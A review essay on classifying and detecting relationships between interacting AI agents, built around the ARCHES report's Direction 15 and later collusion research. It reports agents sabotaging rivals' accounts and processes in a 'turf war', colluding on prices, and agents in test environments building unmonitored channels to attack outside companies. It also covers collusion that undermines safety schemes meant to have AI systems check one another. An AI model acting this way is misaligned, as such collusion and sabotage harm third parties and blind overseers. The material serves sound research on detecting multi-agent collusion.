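# Classifying and detecting relationships between interacting AI systems

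## What did the ARCHES report ask researchers to classify and detect?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers that act in the same setting and affect one another's results. The members can be people, robots or programs, but here they are AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of a task. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents already traded assets worth millions of dollars and recommended actions to commanders in battle. The person or institution responsible for such a group is its overseer. An overseer who studies the agents one at a time can miss a lot about how they interact. For example, two agents that behave well alone may get in each other's way, or some agents may form a coalition, a subgroup whose members act together whether or not anyone intended it.

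Classifying relationships between agents means deciding which kinds there are and defining each kind well enough to measure it. Detecting a relationship means using the available evidence to tell which kind holds in a particular group. An exact definition does not always make detection possible, because it may depend on facts that no overseer can observe, such as an agent's real goals. Computer scientists took up the subject long before today's AI. Ashri, Luck and d'Inverno presented *On Identifying and Managing Relationships in Multi-Agent Systems* at a leading AI conference in 2003. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, June 2020) made it a problem for AI safety as well. The report describes 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI, the fifteenth of which is "Relationship taxonomy and detection".

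### One stakeholder, several systems

Critch and Krueger treat the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more systems. They sort their research directions by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, in that order, which gives single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi delegation. Within each class they consider three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is conveying to the system what it should do, and control is keeping or regaining control of the situation when the other two fail. Direction 15 belongs to single/multi comprehension, where one stakeholder tries to understand several systems. The stakeholder may be an institution if it is united enough to be treated as one person. Critch and Krueger file each direction under the simplest case to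 which it applies, so Direction 15 can also apply to more complex cases, and their scenarios for it include rival developers.

ARCHES expects that there will normally be several powerful AI systems, because once somebody builds one that people can delegate to, its creators have a motive to sell copies and other groups have a motive to reproduce it.

A company's fleet of delivery robots could be seen as several systems or as one large machine with many moving parts. Critch and Krueger distinguish the two using a criterion they call operational separation. Units count as separate when each has relatively high-bandwidth links among its own sensors, processors and actuators (the parts that act on the world), and only relatively low-bandwidth links to the other units. By this test, robots that exchange short radio messages are several systems, while one robot with four processors on a fast internal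 connection is a single system. Separation is a matter of degree, so some groups will fall in between. Critch and Krueger still prefer this criterion because calling the whole group one agent would hide the hard problem of how to divide the work and how much independence to leave each unit.

ARCHES uses "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate. A group can therefore count as a single system, with dangers that none of its members poses alone.

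### Beyond "cooperative" and "competitive"

Direction 15 starts from the observation that the method used to train a group of agents for useful work, such as deliveries or waste collection, affects whether they end up cooperating or competing. Critch and Krueger ask which other descriptors of relationships researchers could quantify to better understand, predict and perhaps improve the group's behaviour. This is a fairly demanding standard, because a descriptor must be measurable and the measurement must help predict what the group will do next.

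ARCHES uses an office example to illustrate the question of whether a relationship is cooperative or competitive. Alice and Bob send out a weekly newsletter. Alice always asks to see it before Bob sends it, and she keeps insisting even though Bob has said that he finds this unnecessary.

The answer depends on facts we can't learn from the quarrel. Perhaps Alice and Bob both want the best for the newsletter, and each knows this of the other, but Alice doesn't trust Bob's judgement. Perhaps she doubts his loyalty to the company or the project. Or perhaps she trusts his judgement completely and keeps the review only so that other people know the newsletter has her approval. In the first and third cases, they want the same thing. In the second, Alice suspects they don't, but she may be wrong, and the friction would be the same even if Bob were entirely loyal.

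An observer who counted Alice's requests and Bob's objections would record the same data in all three cases, but different things would end the dispute in each. If Alice doubts Bob's competence, a long run of faultless issues should reassure her. If she doubts his loyalty, it should reassure her less, since a disloyal colleague can also produce good newsletters for a while. If she cares only about visible approval, she might be content to put her name on an issue she hasn't read. The label "competitive" would therefore be misleading in at least two cases, and an overseer who acted on it would probably apply the wrong remedy. Even for this small office, a taxonomy would need separate entries for what each party wants, what each believes about the other, and what each does.

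### War and coalition

Critch and Krueger care about such distinctions because they bear on human survival, and their argument uses two terms they define. A *prepotent* AI system is one whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse. A *misaligned prepotent* system is one whose deployment humanity would not survive.

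In the first of their two scenarios, AI systems go to war with one another and leave an environment in which people cannot live. No single system has to be prepotent for this to happen. Critch and Krueger count the warring systems as one aggregate system, which humanity does not survive. How detection could help depends on how the war came about. If hostile development teams built the systems, other "peacekeeping" AI systems might detect the violent relationship and enforce a peace, though Critch and Krueger do not say how. If the developers never expected a war, or not one so intense, detection would warn them that their systems were turning violent towards others, and they could recall them.

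The second scenario is an unexpected coalition of AI systems that leads to a runaway loss of power for humanity. Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger describe a milder version, in which cooperating systems turn out to be capable of bargaining collectively with states or powerful corporations. They say less here about what a detector would do, but suggest that identifying and analysing relationships "might be among the first steps" towards prevention. A detector would add nothing in another case they consider, where everyone sees the coalition coming but human institutions fail to join forces against it.

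Neither end of a scale from competitive to cooperative is safe, because the war involves too little cooperation and the coalition too much. An overseer cannot judge whether the agents' cooperation is good without knowing who is cooperating with whom, and at whose expense.

### Would failure be informative?

Critch and Krueger argue that research on relationships between AI systems would be useful whatever it found. If the relationships between nearly prepotent systems prove too complex to arrange in a manner that is "legibly safe for humanity", researchers could press for a policy of developing at most one very powerful AI system, or none if sharing one system among many stakeholders also proved too difficult. If the relationships look manageable, such systems might keep one another in check, and a world with several of them could be made safer.

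The first half of this argument needs more support than it gets. A research programme can fail because the relationships are unmanageable or because its methods are poor, and the two failures look alike from outside. For example, the detector in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) searches for coalitions by measuring how much the internal states of each pair of agents reveal about each other. The paper warns that this can miss dependence that involves more than two agents at once. Suppose agents A and B each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and agent C holds a 1 exactly when the other two differ. Any two of the bits look independent, yet together they determine the third. A detector that works pair by pair would miss this relationship because of its method, even though the relationship exists.

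Researchers would need more evidence to attribute a negative result to the systems themselves. They could prove that no method with a given kind of access would succeed. Or they could show that their methods recover known relationships in simple groups but recover steadily fewer as the agents become more capable, which would at least suggest where the difficulty comes from. Neither finding would show that the relationships are dangerous.

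A more charitable reading rests on the word "legibly". It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy several very powerful systems, and an overseer who cannot tell how the systems relate has not met that burden, whatever the reason. That seems right, but it makes the case for restraint provisional, since a better method could overturn it the following year. The recommended policy is also at odds with Critch and Krueger's own prediction about copying, since the incentives to multiply powerful systems would remain after researchers reported a negative result.

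AI systems can check one another only if they do not collude. Hammond and colleagues list collusion in adversarial safety schemes, which set AI systems against one another, among the implications of multi-agent risk for AI safety. The detector would have to keep working after deployment, on systems that might gain by hiding what they do. Critch and Krueger worry that selection could favour individual systems that obscure capabilities people would consider dangerous. They do not extend this worry to relationships between systems in their account of Direction 15, although it applies there at least as strongly.

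### Build first, then classify

Critch and Krueger suggest starting by putting the year's leading kind of AI into social dilemmas and classifying the interesting behaviours that emerge. In 2020 that was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. One of their examples is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, a 2017 study by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind.

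A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each has some reason not to. When two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting, there are four possible payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

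Leibo and colleagues objected that real-life cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour, not a single choice. It also comes in degrees, and an agent has to learn how to do it. They therefore built two small video games and had pairs of agents learn to play them, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment.

In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from play for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents were highly aggressive when apples were scarce or rivals were removed for a long time, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were brief.

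In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are near. The measure here was the average number of wolves present at a capture, which rose with the radius and with the bonus for capturing the prey together. The wolves found two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

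Leibo and colleagues compared the games by sorting trained agents into cooperators and defectors, playing them against one another and entering the average scores in a two-by-two payoff table. Both games yielded Prisoner's Dilemmas, though Wolfpack also produced other classic dilemmas under some settings. The two games could therefore look the same in a payoff table, but when the researchers gave the agents larger neural networks, the Gathering agents defected more and the Wolfpack agents defected less. Their explanation is that a larger network lets agents learn the harder skill, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting as a pair in Wolfpack.

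The study provides what Critch and Krueger wanted from Direction 15, a number that describes how agents treat each other and responds sensibly to changes in their circumstances. It also shows that the players' payoffs alone don't determine how their behaviour will change as they become more capable. But the beam-firing rate is meaningful only in Gathering. The researchers had designed both games, knew every payoff, and could decide in advance which behaviour to count as defection, with a middle range for agents that were neither clearly cooperating nor clearly defecting. Someone overseeing agents in the real world would have few of these advantages.

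Critch and Krueger call this method "build first, understand later" and warn that it will become less satisfying and less safe as AI improves, especially if systems come close to prepotence. Researchers can classify the behaviour of such a group only after it exists. Critch and Krueger also wanted a methodology that would still work if engineers changed how they build AI. They thought this might require complementing experiments with an approach from first principles, in the language of game theory or economics. The 2017 study suggests that theory also needs experiments, since the payoff table alone did not show the effect of network size.

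Experiments on social dilemmas have since moved on to agents that run on large language models. In one case study in Hammond and colleagues, cooperation failed to evolve culturally among such agents. Direction 15's own influence on later research is harder to find. Hammond and colleagues cite ARCHES for framing catastrophic risk as a matter of delegation and for the point that agents faithful to different people can still come into conflict, but they classify multi-agent failures by their own scheme. Berg and colleagues have an aim close to Direction 15's but do not cite ARCHES.

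## What kinds of relationship can hold between AI systems?

In the newsletter example, what Alice and Bob wanted was separate from what they did. Relationships between AI agents have at least four aspects that need separating: interests, conduct, dependence and influence. Interests are how well each possible outcome serves each agent's goal, as its payoffs or instructions define it. Conduct is what the agents do to or for one another, whatever their interests. An agent depends on another when it needs the other's action or resource to reach its goal, and it influences another when its action changes what the other does. Everyday words such as "partner" and "rival" don't distinguish between these aspects, but each can change while the others stay the same.

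### Interests and conduct

Interests are the easiest of the four to write down exactly, provided that every outcome has a number. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a team game, in which both players receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the payoffs are a and b, each player's shared part is (a + b)/2. The opposed part is (a − b)/2 for the first player and (b − a)/2 for the second. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma, the split looks like this:

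| What the two agents do | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the shared part, an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting loses 0.5 if the other cooperates and 1.5 if the other defects. In the opposed part, it gains 2.5 in either case. The gain always exceeds the loss, so a self-interested agent defects. Kalai and Kalai also combine the two parts into a single cooperative-competitive value, which is each player's best payoff in the team game plus the payoff it can guarantee itself in the zero-sum game. Here it is 3 + 0 for each agent. Players can count on receiving this value only if they can make binding agreements and pay one another.

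The method also assumes that both payoffs are on the same scale, such as dollars. If we double the second agent's payoffs, its preferences stay the same, but the shared part becomes largest when the first agent cooperates and the second defects. This seriously limits the method for agents whose goals come as written instructions. If one agent must make a program secure and another must make it fast, nobody has said how much speed is worth a unit of security.

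Even when payoffs are known exactly, they may not determine whether agents cooperate, because the same payoffs can support both lasting cooperation and lasting defection. Suppose two agents play the game above repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability p of another. Each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. An agent that defects first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. It gains nothing by defecting first if 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), which holds whenever p is at least one half. Mutual defection is also stable if both agents always defect, since an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1 in that round and wouldn't change what the other does later.

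Which of these occurs depends on circumstances outside the payoff table. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes that firms can sustain collusion more easily when there are few of them, they meet often, they can see one another's moves, newcomers find it hard to enter, and they can punish cheats.

Groups of language models have both cooperated and defected. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, cite agents that began to cooperate in competitive settings without being told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of the company's Claude models. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

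### Dependence and influence

Two agents can depend on each other even when they have different goals. Research on dependence goes back at least to *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta, 1992), which took a first step towards a computational theory of it. According to *Bounded autonomy* (2007), which summarises a later book by Conte and Castelfranchi, an agent depends on a resource when it needs the resource for an action that serves one of its goals, and on another agent when it needs that agent to act. Conte and Sichman represented these relations as a dependence network, which *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (2020) treats as a graph with arrows between agents.

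Dependence between two agents can take three forms:

- Unilateral dependence runs one way. A coding agent may be unable to release its work until a reviewing agent approves it, while the reviewer needs nothing from the coder.
- Mutual dependence means that each agent needs the other for the same goal, as when two robots must carry a beam that neither can lift alone.
- Reciprocal dependence means that each needs the other for a different goal. For example, one agent may hold data that another needs for a forecast, while the other controls computing time that the first needs for a simulation.

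Mutual and reciprocal dependence pose different problems for an overseer. Two robots carrying a beam depend on each other mutually, and neither gains by dropping its end. When dependence is reciprocal, as when agents trade data for computing time, the one that delivers first may get nothing in return. *A Multi-agent Based Digital Preservation Model* (2014) notes that agents may not know they depend on each other.

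Need is also harder to observe than use. *Teams without teams* (2026) measures dependence as the share of recorded actions that build on somebody else's contribution. By this measure, an agent that edits a colleague's file depends on the colleague, even if it could have written the file itself.

Castelfranchi and colleagues argued that dependence predicts influence. If A depends on B, A has a reason to influence B, and B has some power to influence A. But agents that depend on one another may still have too little influence on one another, as Anthropic found with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The agents had the same goal and needed one another's information, because the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option and the facts that should have decided for the right one were held by individual agents. A single agent with all the facts was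 right almost every time. In groups of most models, the decisive facts had too little influence on the vote, and the majority chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, managed about 85 per cent.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed a way to measure influence in 2019. Write a_A for the action A takes, a_B for B's action, and s for what B can observe:

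influence of A on B = D_KL [ p(a_B | a_A, s) ‖ Σ_a′ p(a_B | a′, s) · p(a′ | s) ]

The first term gives the probabilities of B's possible actions, given what A actually did. The sum gives those probabilities averaged over everything A might have done, weighted by how likely each action was. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and is zero if they are identical. Suppose A signals "left" or "right" with equal probability, and B follows the signal nine times out of ten. Averaged over both signals, B is equally likely to go either way. Each signal changes those odds to nine to one, an influence of about 0.53 bits. If B ignored the signals, the influence would be zero.

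Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others, and Hammond and colleagues list this among the methods that have improved cooperation in social dilemmas. The measure does not show whether the influence is beneficial. B would score the same 0.53 bits if it did the opposite of the signal nine times out of ten.

The counterfactual part of the formula matters because copies of one model often act alike without affecting one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same programming task simultaneously, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name. An observer relying only on matching behaviour would have inferred that the agents influenced one another. To apply the formula, though, the observer needs B's decision rule or a good model of it, since nobody sees how B would have responded to actions that A didn't take.

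### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify relationships by how they fail. They consider whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete, and whether the agents' goals are identical, partly shared or completely opposed.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot fit their actions together to reach it. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule of moving right to let emergency vehicles pass, and another on the Indian rule of moving left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

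Anthropic saw miscoordination on a larger scale when it asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. In the largest swarms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them into the main version, often because the changes clashed. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but only by working mostly in their own files. Their improvement therefore came from depending less on each other, which would not be clear from the number of merged changes alone. Sonnet 5 agents managed to share files and still merge their changes.

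Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly shared goals that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. This definition covers both wars and overfished lakes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they sent it far more requests than it could handle. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests it received.

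Anthropic also tested a more hostile case, in which three copies of a model had four hours to translate the same program, each into a different language. The copies did not know about one another at first. The company ran 120 episodes per model. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing rival processes, and disguised malicious code as a rival's. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first locked the others out.

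This "turf war" looks like conflict, but the definition gives odd results if each agent's only goal is to see the program in its own language. If one agent locks the others out and finishes, this is not conflict, because any outcome better for the losers would be worse for the winner. If all three stand down, it is conflict, because letting one finish would help that agent without hurting the others. The definition classifies both cases correctly only if the agents' goals also include things their users would care about, such as undamaged accounts. An overseer who takes the agents' instructions literally may therefore misclassify their relationship.

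AI systems collude when they cooperate in a setting where we want them to compete. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

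Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. The turf war only partly supports this. The strongest model made peace most often, but Anthropic found that models of its class often locked out their rivals first.

This taxonomy covers only failures, so it can't describe groups that work well, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits of multi-agent systems. In one example of such benefits, Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, giving them a forum for coordination and instructions to review one another's findings. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, and its members built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Agents working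 independently found 21 flaws, using about a quarter as much text. In the code that both searched, the two methods cost about the same per flaw but found mostly different ones. An overseer would want to describe this kind of relationship too, if only to notice when it changes. The taxonomy also doesn't record which agents depend on or influence which others, so it can classify two groups' failures as the same even when their causes are quite different.

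### What counts as collusion?

Hammond and colleagues use "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Other researchers use the term more narrowly. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), for example, applies it only when the agents coordinate secretly.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023) defines collusion as joint benefit at a victim's expense. The definition leaves out secrecy and intention, since the harm can occur without either. It compares two joint policies, each specifying how all the agents behave. One policy is weakly collusive relative to the other if there are at least two colluders, all of whom do better under it, while every victim does worse. It is strongly collusive if both policies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

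*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies a weak test with colluders and victims to two games. In one game, the harm came mainly from hindering the victims rather than from the colluders' gains, so an overseer watching for unusual profits could have missed most of it.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion for a detector that reads models' internal activity. Rose and colleagues object that language models may have no coherent payoffs, and that an agent can collude at one moment and be a victim the next. In their definition, members of a subgroup communicate, and this leads them to take actions that the operator counts as harmful. Watching what another agent has done counts as communication. Ideally, they would also require that the agents would not have acted this way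 without the communication. Overseers can't always rerun events to check this, so they settle for a correlation between the communication and the actions.

These definitions classify a recent security incident differently. According to Rose and colleagues, OpenAI agents confined to closed test environments exploited a flaw in a tool for installing software. They used it to build unmonitored channels between themselves and to coordinate attacks on outsiders, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This cooperation was unwanted and, by the operator's standards, harmful. But no agent ended up worse off, and it is unclear whether any ended up better off, so Rose and colleagues conclude that the definition of Foxabbott et al. does not fit. One could reply by counting Hugging Face as a player in the game. One player would then be worse off, but what the attackers gained would still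 be unclear.

The result is reversed if several copies of one model all open with a high price before any has seen another's. The sellers gain and the buyers lose compared with a competitive market, so Foxabbott et al. would count this as weak collusion if the buyers are players. Rose et al. would not, because the copies did not communicate. It is less clear whether Hammond et al. would, since it is doubtful that agents that have never interacted are cooperating.

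An overseer therefore has to choose a definition before looking for evidence. Foxabbott et al.'s test requires payoffs and a baseline to compare them with, as does the regret measure in *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework for cooperative agents. Rose and colleagues' test requires a list of harmful actions and a record of who could have learned what from whom.

### Does collusion belong to the pair or to the agent?

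All three definitions describe collusion as something a group does. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested how much collusion remains when the group changes. Two copies of a model played a series of episodes in which each checked a piece of Python code for bugs and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the complete log of the other's checks. These logs were thousands of characters long, but the channel between the agents carried only two rounds of 200 characters, so an agent could obey the rules only by rejecting. However, each correct judgement of the other's work earned 10 points, which usually favoured accepting.

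In pairs that never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted. Cahyono considered a rewarded pair to be colluding once both agents had accepted in two episodes. He then saved the agents' memories and resumed play from that point under different conditions, using 15 saved pairs for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
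|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Collusion continued after the incentive that produced it had ended, which is further evidence that conduct doesn't simply follow interests. Whether the pair still counts as colluding again depends on the definition. Neither agent gains by accepting once the reward has stopped, so the pair no longer meets the definition of Foxabbott et al., although its behaviour barely changed in two of the three models.

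Replacing one agent did not reliably end collusion. The newcomer always rejected while there was no reward, but the agent that stayed kept accepting in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both cases. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model.

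Mutual acceptance is therefore a property of the pair, but much of the readiness to accept comes from the individual agent. That readiness is stored in the agent's memory, not in the underlying model, because a fresh copy of the same model starts by rejecting. It still depends somewhat on the partner, since both GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer than with their old partners, with whom they had accepted 88 and 100 per cent of the time respectively. Cahyono contrasts this with older pricing programs that learn by trial and error, which stop colluding when they meet a new rival because each has adapted to the one it trained with.

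Where the habit was stored in memory also varied between models. Deleting only the past messages between the agents ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, cut it to 45 per cent for Gemini, and left it at 100 per cent for DeepSeek. To be sure of resetting such agents, an overseer would have to wipe their entire memory.

These figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used a single type of game and selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. The agents also may not have been conspiring. When he told them that complete logs would now fit through the channel, and planted faults in one agent's work, the other accepted the work in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek and in 2 of 45 for Gemini. An agent trying to protect its partner would have accepted more often. It seems likelier that each agent had learned to accept a summary when it couldn't get the full log.

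## Can a relationship be read from what the systems do and say?

Cahyono could check whether his code reviewers were protecting each other by changing the rules and running the game again. Overseers usually can't do this, so they must work out the relationship from a record of what the agents did and wrote to one another. To find out how reliable such readings are, researchers need ground truth, which is independent knowledge of the real relationship. They may have a good deal of it in a small game with known rules, but in a real incident they may have only the record.

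### Who handed over the onion?

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, devised a way to find dependence in a log of actions. They built it for teams of one person and one AI agent, but nothing in the method requires a human, and they also applied it to agents playing with copies of themselves. Their test was *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. The method has four steps:

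1. Describe each moment of the game as a list of facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter".
2. Describe each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before a player can take it, and by its effects, which are the facts it makes true.
3. Find every pair of actions in which the effect of one player's action supplies a precondition for a later action by the other.
4. Follow the object that links the two actions to see where it ends up.

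If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the first action creates a condition that the second requires. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a soup, as the goal requires, and the exchange doesn't loop. This means that the giver doesn't get the onion back in the same state, and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before. Two cooks who pass one onion back and forth produce many matching pairs of actions but no constructive exchange.

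The result of the second test depends on how much detail the observer uses to describe the object. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a nurse in a rescue team who hands a medical kit to a colleague to free up space, then takes it back to treat a victim. The exchange is useful, but it counts as a loop unless the observer's description of the kit includes why it changed hands.

The researchers compared the number of constructive exchanges with each team's score. In one kitchen, where neither player could make soup alone, human-AI teams with higher scores also had more constructive exchanges (correlation 0.81). In another kitchen, where each player could do the whole job, the correlation was only 0.19. Two agents trained by different methods each scored 120 in that kitchen when paired with copies of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and the other 1.8. A high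 score is therefore good evidence of cooperation only if no player can do the task alone.

The logs also show that the agents ignored between 70 and 98 per cent of the exchanges their human partners started in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. Where cooperation was necessary, they ignored about 40 per cent.

Biswas and colleagues had unusually good ground truth. They knew every rule, and they knew from the layout of each kitchen whether the players needed each other. In one experiment they also knew the partner's plan, because the partner was a program they had written to always leave onions on the counter for the other cook. Two of the four kinds of agent never used those onions.

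Even so, the method measures only part of the relationship. Like the measure in *Teams without teams*, it records whether one cook used what the other provided, not whether the help was needed. The second cook might easily have fetched an onion alone. The method also counts an onion put down by accident as help, and it gives a score of zero to two cooks who sensibly divide the kitchen and never exchange anything. It doesn't look for actions that destroy what the other player needs, although the same logs would contain them. Someone must also write down the preconditions and effects of every action, which is feasible in a kitchen with a handful of moves but much harder for agents that can write any program.

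### When messages and actions disagree

Agents built on language models also talk, which gives overseers a second kind of evidence. *Colosseum* compares the two kinds in groups with one assigned objective, such as dividing software tasks so that the most important work gets done at low cost. A score F measures how well the group's choices serve that objective. The regret caused by a coalition S is

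regret = F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_rest)

Here x\* is the best set of choices the group could make or, in practice, the choices it makes when nobody colludes. The coalition's choices are x_S, and x_rest is a baseline for everyone else's. If a group normally scores 100, and two members take the easy tasks and lower the score to 88, their regret is 12. The two count as collusive if their regret exceeds a threshold.

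Regret can be a misleading sign of a coalition. Two clumsy agents might lose the group the same 12 points by accident, and a coalition can profit while doing the group little harm. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage over the other agents, while the group's regret stayed at the level seen in honest groups.

*Colosseum* therefore adds a measure called coalition advantage. The auditor first calculates each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average shortfall among outsiders minus the average among members. The auditor has to know who the members are, so the measure is better for testing a suspected coalition than for discovering one. Another language model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

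The main experiment covered nineteen models. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel but didn't mention collusion in the agents' instructions. In a second version, they also told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The table compares both versions with groups that had only a public channel.

| Change compared with a public channel only | Private channel | Private channel and instruction |
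|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

The average message rating rose by 0.51 points with the private channel alone, a small but statistically significant change. The evidence from actions is weaker, because the average rise in coalition advantage was not significant and about half of the models would show some rise by chance. GPT-4.1-mini did show a significant advantage in a longer test, but the researchers had chosen it because its effect looked large in the first test. Across models, the change in messages did not correlate significantly with the change in actions.

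Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose ordinary actions, which *Colosseum* calls "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage from instructions to collude, even when the researchers let them choose first and better options were available. An overseer would have needed the messages to detect the attempt and the actions to avoid overestimating the damage. Missing the attempt could matter a good deal if a more capable model later took over the same job.

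*Colosseum* also concludes that most models are prone to "unprompted collusion" when given a private channel. Its own sample message doesn't support this. One agent tells another that it will take a high-priority poster task that suits its skills, agrees that the other should take a support task or another poster task, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. This is an ordinary division of labour and doesn't favour the pair over the group. In the sample from agents instructed to collude, by contrast, one agent suggests nudging the others about the posters so that the pair can avoid the heavy work.

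The message also doesn't meet the paper's formal definition of unprompted collusion, which requires agents to behave as if they gave some weight to a coalition's separate goal without being told to. The paper's discussion of the message puts that weight at approximately zero.

The researchers knew what a pair was supposed to be doing only in the version of the experiment where they told it to favour itself. In the other version they only added a channel, so they didn't know whether the pair had any separate goal, and two agents with an extra channel will naturally use it to divide up work. One of the judge's rating scales describes a score of 2 as coordination "that could be normal cooperation". Three people who rated 36 of the transcripts agreed with the judge fairly well on the simplest scale and less well on the other two, but agreement shows only that the people and the model read the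 same words in similar ways. The paper concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. A useful control would be to give the pair a second channel that everyone else could read.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Actions are just as easy to misread without the words that accompany them. Wikipedia has long relied on bots, simple programs that make routine edits from their own accounts. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) analysed all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. It measured disagreement by counting reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

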